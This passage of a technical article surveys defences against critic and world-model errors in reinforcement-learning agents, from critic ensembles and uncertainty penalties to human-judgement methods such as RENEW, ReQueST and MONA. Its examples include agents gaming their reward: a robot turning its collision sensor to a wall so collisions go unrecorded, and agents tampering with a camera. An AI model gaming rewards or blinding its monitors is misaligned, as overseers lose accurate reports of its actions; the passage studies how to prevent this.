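Turner and Byrnes therefore agree that a planner that searches widely for the lowest predicted cost is dangerous, but they disagree about whether capable agents have to work that way. Turner's alternative relies on training that produces the right concerns, and CoinRun shows how easily training can produce an agent that goes right instead of one that seeks the coin. LeCun's planner searches for the lowest predicted cost afresh at every decision, so it differs from a policy that only carries habits from its training.

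## Methods that limit critic error and what they cost

Today's agents include defences against errors in their critics and world models. Most reduce only one or two of the four errors (fit, cost-prediction, dynamics and specification error). The defences usually make the agent give up some good behaviour along with the bad.

### Pessimistic critics

Training steers the actor towards states where the critic underestimates cost. To limit this, TD3 introduced a method, later adopted by SAC, that trains two critics from different random weights and uses the higher of their predicted costs in the training targets. In states where both critics have trained, their predictions nearly agree, so using the higher one changes little. In a state where neither has trained, such as the harbour gate that rollouts reach only in their last step, the predictions depend on the random starting weights and can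 differ widely.

Two critics can still both be too low. Suppose the true remaining cost at the gate is 100, while untrained critics predict 60 on average with a standard deviation of 30. On a familiar street the true cost is 40 and the critics differ by a standard deviation of only 1. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest prediction is on average:

| Number of critics | Gate (true cost 100) | Familiar street (true cost 40) |
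|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 77 | 40.6 |
| 10 | 106 | 41.5 |
| 50 | 127 | 42.2 |

Sims and colleagues proposed RAVL (reach-aware value learning) to address edge-of-reach states. It uses a larger ensemble of critics and an extra loss term that keeps their predictions diverse. Unlike agents that penalize model uncertainty, RAVL kept working when the team replaced the learned model with the true simulator.

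Limiting critic error takes more computation and makes the actor too cautious. With fifty critics, the robot avoids a gate whose penalty they overestimate by 27. Wu and colleagues saw the same trade-off with safety critics, where too much pessimism reduced the task reward.

Extra critics reduce only fit error. In the plaza example, all fifty critics would train on the same imagined crossings, so their estimates would settle near the model's cost of 33, although the cost of a real crossing is 50.

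### Penalties for an uncertain model

Other methods train an ensemble of world models and make the agent avoid places where the models are uncertain. MOPO (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty to each imagined cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = \hat c(s,a) + \kappa\,u(s,a)$$

Here u measures the models' uncertainty about what follows action a, and the designers choose the weight κ.

MOReL (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) instead halts a rollout when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and moves the agent to a state it can never leave. That state must carry a large penalty. Otherwise, a robot penalized 1 per second would head for unfamiliar streets because halting would stop the penalties, just as a falsely predicted ending does. COMBO, a related method from 2021, directly lowers the critic's value estimates for unfamiliar actions, without measuring uncertainty.

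A short argument explains why pessimism works. Let J(π) be the real cost of a policy and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its penalised cost in the model. Suppose the penalty is large enough that $\tilde J(\pi) \ge J(\pi)$ for every policy. If $\hat\pi$ has the lowest penalised cost, then for any other policy π

$$J(\hat\pi) \le \tilde J(\hat\pi) \le \tilde J(\pi) = J(\pi) + \big[\tilde J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big]$$

The chosen policy's real cost can therefore exceed π's by at most the amount that the model's estimate, including any penalty, overstates π's cost. If the model correctly predicts a cost of 45 for a familiar road and adds no penalty, the robot's real cost will be at most 45, whatever mistakes the model makes elsewhere.

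The same inequality also shows how the penalty can make the robot reject a better path. Suppose an unfamiliar canal path has a true cost of 35, but the penalty raises its predicted cost to 50. The robot stays on the road, which costs 10 more than the canal path on every trip. Bhamidipaty and colleagues make this objection to MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, which all give up coverage of unfamiliar situations in exchange for robustness.

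MOBILE, a later method that uses such a penalty, scored at or above expert level on five of the nine walking-robot datasets that Sims and colleagues used. But its performance collapsed when it was given a perfect model, which left it without a penalty. This suggests that the penalty had also been protecting the agent from fit error by keeping the actor away from states on which the critic had never trained.

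### When every model makes the same mistake

The guarantee requires a large enough penalty wherever the model underestimates the cost, but disagreement between models doesn't always provide one. For a fixed true value, the average squared error of an ensemble's members is

$$\text{(error of their average prediction)}^2 + \text{variance between them}$$

An agent can calculate the variance but not the first term, because it doesn't know the true value. Models tend to disagree where the data don't determine the answer, since each model's random starting weights then influence its estimate. They agree where the data or the networks' design leads them all to the same answer, even if it is wrong.

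Suppose five models learn the risk of crossing the plaza, each from its own random resample of the same 100 recorded crossings. If one recording contains a collision, each resample has a 37% chance of missing it, but the chance that all five miss it is only 0.7%, so at least one model will almost always predict a risk of collision. If none of the recordings contains a collision, all five models will predict that the plaza is safe. Their predictions match, so the penalty is zero, and adding another hundred models wouldn't help.

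The networks' design can also lead them to make the same errors. If one network wrongly predicts a move into a wall, as in Borderworld, four others of the same design probably will too. Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider agreement between models a reliable sign of accuracy in small grid puzzles, but a noisier one in tasks with continuous states.

### Short rollouts from recorded states

Another approach keeps imagined states close to recorded ones. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu et al., 2019) introduced MBPO, which starts short imagined rollouts from many points in recorded episodes instead of imagining whole episodes, then trains SAC on the imagined steps. MBPO learned simulated locomotion tasks from much less real experience than SAC alone.

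If each imagined step has a 1% chance of going wrong, about 5% of rollouts contain a mistake after 5 steps, 14% after 15 and 95% after 300. Short rollouts avoid most of this accumulated dynamics error and can still cover the end of a long task, because some start there. They don't prevent mistakes in the first step.

Shortening rollouts makes the agent rely more on the critic and leaves more states at the edge of reach. In Sims and colleagues' experiments, the offline agents whose predicted values exploded used rollouts of only one to five steps. Shorter rollouts can therefore replace dynamics error with fit error. They also don't bring the agent within the safe horizon, because that horizon depends on the discount factor.

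### Dreamer 4's penalty for unfamiliar behaviour

Dreamer 4 limits how far its actor can depart from a frozen copy that imitates human players. With N imagined states in a batch, the penalty is

$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s_i)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s_i)}{\pi_{\text{prior}}(a|s_i)}, \qquad \beta = 0.3$$

where $\pi_{\text{prior}}$ is the imitation policy. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It becomes large when the actor often takes actions that the players almost never took, but stays small when the actor drops one of their habits. The original PMPO method used the opposite direction. Hafner and colleagues reversed it to keep the actor within reasonable behaviour.

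A simplified case shows how strong this limit is. Suppose the actor has two actions in some state, one always cheaper than the critic's baseline and the other always dearer. Suppose also that the actor can adjust its behaviour in this state without affecting others. PMPO's push towards the cheap action and the penalty's pull back towards imitation balance when

$$\log\frac{\text{odds of the cheap action now}}{\text{its odds under imitation}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{\alpha}{f_{\text{cheap}}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{f_{\text{dear}}}\right)$$

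where $f_{\text{cheap}}$ and $f_{\text{dear}}$ are the shares of the batch's actions in PMPO's two sets and α = 0.5. If each set contains half the actions, the right-hand side is 6.7, so training can multiply the odds by about 790.

| Probability of the action under imitation | Probability after training |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 44% |
| 0.001% | 0.8% |

PMPO does not use the size of the predicted saving, so the limit is the same for any saving. If the actor instead minimised predicted cost plus the same penalty, the odds would grow by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where Δ is the predicted saving. A false saving of 10 would multiply them by about 3 × 10¹⁴.

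PMPO's limit becomes much looser when the two sets are unequal in size. If baseline errors put 90% of the actions in one set, training can multiply the odds by more than 100 million.

The penalty also restricts real improvements. If players took a useful action once in 100,000 opportunities, the actor would hardly learn to use it. But ordinary actions can be enough to exploit a model. In the large Oasis model of Minecraft, for example, an actor would only have to place a few blocks.

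Even with the penalty, imagination training improved Dreamer 4's imitation policy considerably on the harder milestones:

| Milestone | Success before imagination training | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

In episodes where the agent obtained an iron pickaxe, the average time to get one fell from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Success on the six easiest milestones dropped by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance. Hafner and colleagues call the balance between the terms of the loss highly robust, but they report no run without the penalty, so it is unknown how much exploitation the penalty prevented or how much improvement it held back.

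A penalty of this kind can also reduce specification error, because people's behaviour reflects preferences that the cost formula leaves out. If the recorded drivers always gave way to people in wheelchairs, a robot that stays close to their behaviour would usually give way too, but it would also copy the drivers' bad habits.

### Training on real experience

DreamerV3's replay loss trains the critic partly on recorded rewards, but how much it helps in practice is unclear. Hafner and colleagues removed individual techniques from DreamerV3 on 14 tasks and found that the world model's KL objective mattered most, followed by return normalisation and the two-hot outputs. They do not single out the replay loss. Morihira and colleagues kept the replay loss unchanged in R2-Dreamer to isolate the effect of their new world model, so their comparison doesn't test it either.

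The replay loss also can't fully correct the actor, because the actor trains only on imagined rollouts. In the earlier kerb example, the actor's target for clipping the kerb still contains the predicted penalty of 2 instead of the real 20. The corrected critic helps only with earlier decisions, by assigning a lower value to the state in which the robot clips the kerb.

Newly recorded experience can correct the world model itself. DreamerV3 fills each training batch with the newest sequences first, then adds random ones from the replay buffer. Random sampling alone would take about 4,900 training steps on average to select a given new time step from a full buffer. In Minecraft, the agent would play another 156,000 environment steps in that time and might repeat a mistake that the new data could have corrected.

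The drawback is that the agent has to make its mistakes in the real environment. DreamerV3 learned its Minecraft task from about 1,400 hours of play. Mistakes are harmless in a game, but a robot moving among cyclists could hurt someone. For Dreamer 4, which learned from recordings alone, Hafner and colleagues suggest adding small amounts of corrective online data as a next step.

### Comparing predicted and real costs

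Designers can also test a critic by running the actor in the real environment and comparing the average return with the critic's prediction. This test easily catches very large errors, such as the overestimates that Lin and colleagues found in TD-MPC2.

Rare costs are much harder to check. In the worked example of the four errors, the critic predicts a cost of 36 for crossing the plaza, while the true average under the written formula is 50, made up of 30 for the time and 20 for a 2% risk of a collision costing 1,000. The cost of a single crossing has a standard deviation of 140, so after 100 crossings the standard error of the average is 14, as large as the gap the designers want to detect. There is also a 13% chance that those 100 crossings include no collision, in which case the measured average is 30 and the critic appears to overestimate the cost. The gap reaches two standard errors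 only after 400 crossings, with about eight collisions.

Counting collisions reveals the error faster, but the designers still learn of it from accidents. The model predicts a 0.5% risk per crossing, or one collision in 200 crossings, while the robot will have about four. If the model were right, the chance of four or more would be only 2%.

The gap of −14 combines errors in the critic's fit, the predicted penalties and the predicted dynamics. The designers can find the fit error with long imagined rollouts, as described earlier. They can then find the penalty error by comparing the predicted penalty of 600 for a collision with the recorded 1,000. The rest of the gap is mostly dynamics error.

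The comparison doesn't detect the specification error of −12, because the recorded costs come from the same formula that leaves out people in wheelchairs. It also gives no information about routes the robot doesn't take.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that a model can predict accurately and still rank policies in the wrong order, so a small gap does not prove that the ranking is right. A passing result also applies only to the actor that was tested, and further training may lead that actor to errors the test did not cover.

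### Repairing the world model with human judgement

People can often spot an impossible prediction without being able to do the task themselves. RENEW, the method of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, uses such judgements to repair a world model without further real experience. One round has four steps:

1. Three copies of the world model predict what happens from various starting states, and the program measures how much they disagree.
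2. It picks states with high disagreement more often, chooses actions at random and draws several possible next states from the model.
3. A labeller picks the most realistic outcome. With four candidates, this gives three comparisons between the winner and the others.
4. The models train on these comparisons, and the program measures their disagreement again.

For two possible next states $s'_0$ and $s'_1$, training treats the probability that a person finds the first more realistic as

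$$P(s'_0 \succ s'_1) = \frac{\hat p(s'_0)}{\hat p(s'_0) + \hat p(s'_1)}$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's own predicted probability. Suppose an agent in a maze walks into a wall, and the model gives a 60% chance of passing through and 20% of staying put. It then implies that people prefer the second outcome only 25% of the time. When they choose it, training makes staying put more likely and passing through less likely.

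The labeller's choice can depend on how the question is worded. A person asked which of two routes is better at reaching the goal may choose the shorter one through the wall, which reinforces the exploitation, but may choose the possible route if asked which is more realistic.

The team used 1,600 labels to repair the maze models described earlier. The table shows the percentage of transitions the models predicted correctly, averaged over ten training runs.

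| Maze size | Before repair | Labels for randomly chosen states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Training a model from scratch on comparisons still took about a million labels to reach an error comparable to that of a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. On two simple control tasks with continuous states, choosing states at random worked better than RENEW when each question had two candidates, probably because disagreement predicted error poorly on those tasks.

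The labels in all the experiments came from a program that knew the true dynamics, so the results don't show how well RENEW works when human labellers make mistakes. The team also measured only the models' predictions, not the behaviour of actors trained in them, and a model with 97% accuracy could still contain a shortcut that an actor would exploit.

RENEW suits obvious violations, such as walking through walls, better than rare events. Suppose 2% of crossings end in a collision, and people who compare a safe crossing with a collision always call the safe one more realistic. The training loss would then be lowest if the model gave collisions a probability of zero. For the model to learn the true risk, people would have to prefer the collision in 2% of comparisons, which nobody can judge by eye.

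### Human judgement about goals

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReQueST, a method that addresses specification error. ReQueST generates imagined trajectories, a person rates them, and a reward model is trained on the ratings, all before the agent acts in the real environment. The method searches for trajectories that have very high or very low predicted reward, for which the predictions of an ensemble of reward models differ, or that are unlike those already rated.

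Searching for highly rated trajectories is useful because an actor would seek out the same ones. In the earlier example of a robot that mistakes a poster of smiling faces for happy people, this search would probably find the street with the poster. A person could then give that trip a low rating before the robot ever drove it. In tests on a navigation task and a car-racing game, ReQueST corrected this kind of reward hacking before deployment, though the ratings came from simulated users.

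ReQueST works only as well as people can judge the imagined scenes. If the world model never generates people in wheelchairs, nobody will notice the robot cutting them off. ReQueST doesn't correct the dynamics, so it complements RENEW.

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent on the immediate reward of each action plus an overseer's rating of how useful that action will be in the long run. Later rewards don't affect the training of earlier actions. If rewards are written as costs, the actor minimises $c_t + m(s_t,a_t)$, where $m$ is low if the overseer approves, instead of $c_t + \gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})$.

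Suppose the delivery robot could turn its collision sensor towards a wall, so that later collisions go unrecorded. Ordinary training would reinforce this because it lowers the penalty recorded afterwards. Under MONA, that later reduction doesn't affect training, so the robot learns the trick only if the overseer approves of turning the sensor. In experiments with language models and in a grid world where an agent could interfere with a camera, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned such multi-step tricks, while agents trained with MONA did not.

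MONA also removes the critic's bootstrapped prediction, along with its errors, and the influence of the world model's errors about the future. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out, transitions don't affect a policy's value when γ is 0. But the actor can exploit errors in a network trained to imitate the overseer's ratings, and an overseer can also approve of something harmful.

The drawback is that the agent can't learn a good long-term plan from its results if the overseer doesn't recognise the plan as good. For example, if the overseer doesn't know that the alley ends in stairs, the robot may keep choosing the alley no matter how often it has to turn back.

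### The methods and the four errors

A dash in the table means that the method has no direct effect on that error.

| Method | Fit error | Cost-prediction error | Dynamics error | Specification error | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several critics, RAVL | reduces optimism where critics disagree | – | – | – | computation, excess caution |
| MOPO, MOReL | keeps the actor away from some untrained states | only if uncertainty covers costs | limits exploitation where models are uncertain | – | lost opportunities in unfamiliar places |
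| Short rollouts (MBPO) | can increase it | – | reduces accumulation | – | more reliance on the critic |
| Dreamer 4's behavioural penalty | limits exploitation | limits exploitation | limits exploitation | partly, through human habits | less room to improve |
| DreamerV3's replay loss | – | partly corrects the critic | partly corrects the critic | – | targets that include older actors' choices |
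| New real experience | helps at newly visited states | corrects it where the agent goes | corrects it where the agent goes | – | real accidents |
| Predicted against real cost | detects only the sum of these three errors | detects only the sum | detects only the sum | – | many real trials |
| RENEW | – | – | corrects obvious mistakes | – | human labels |
| ReQueST | – | corrects the learned reward model | – | reduces it where people see the problem | human ratings |
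| MONA | removes bootstrapping | – | removes its effect on later costs | limits multi-step tricks | depends on the overseer's foresight |
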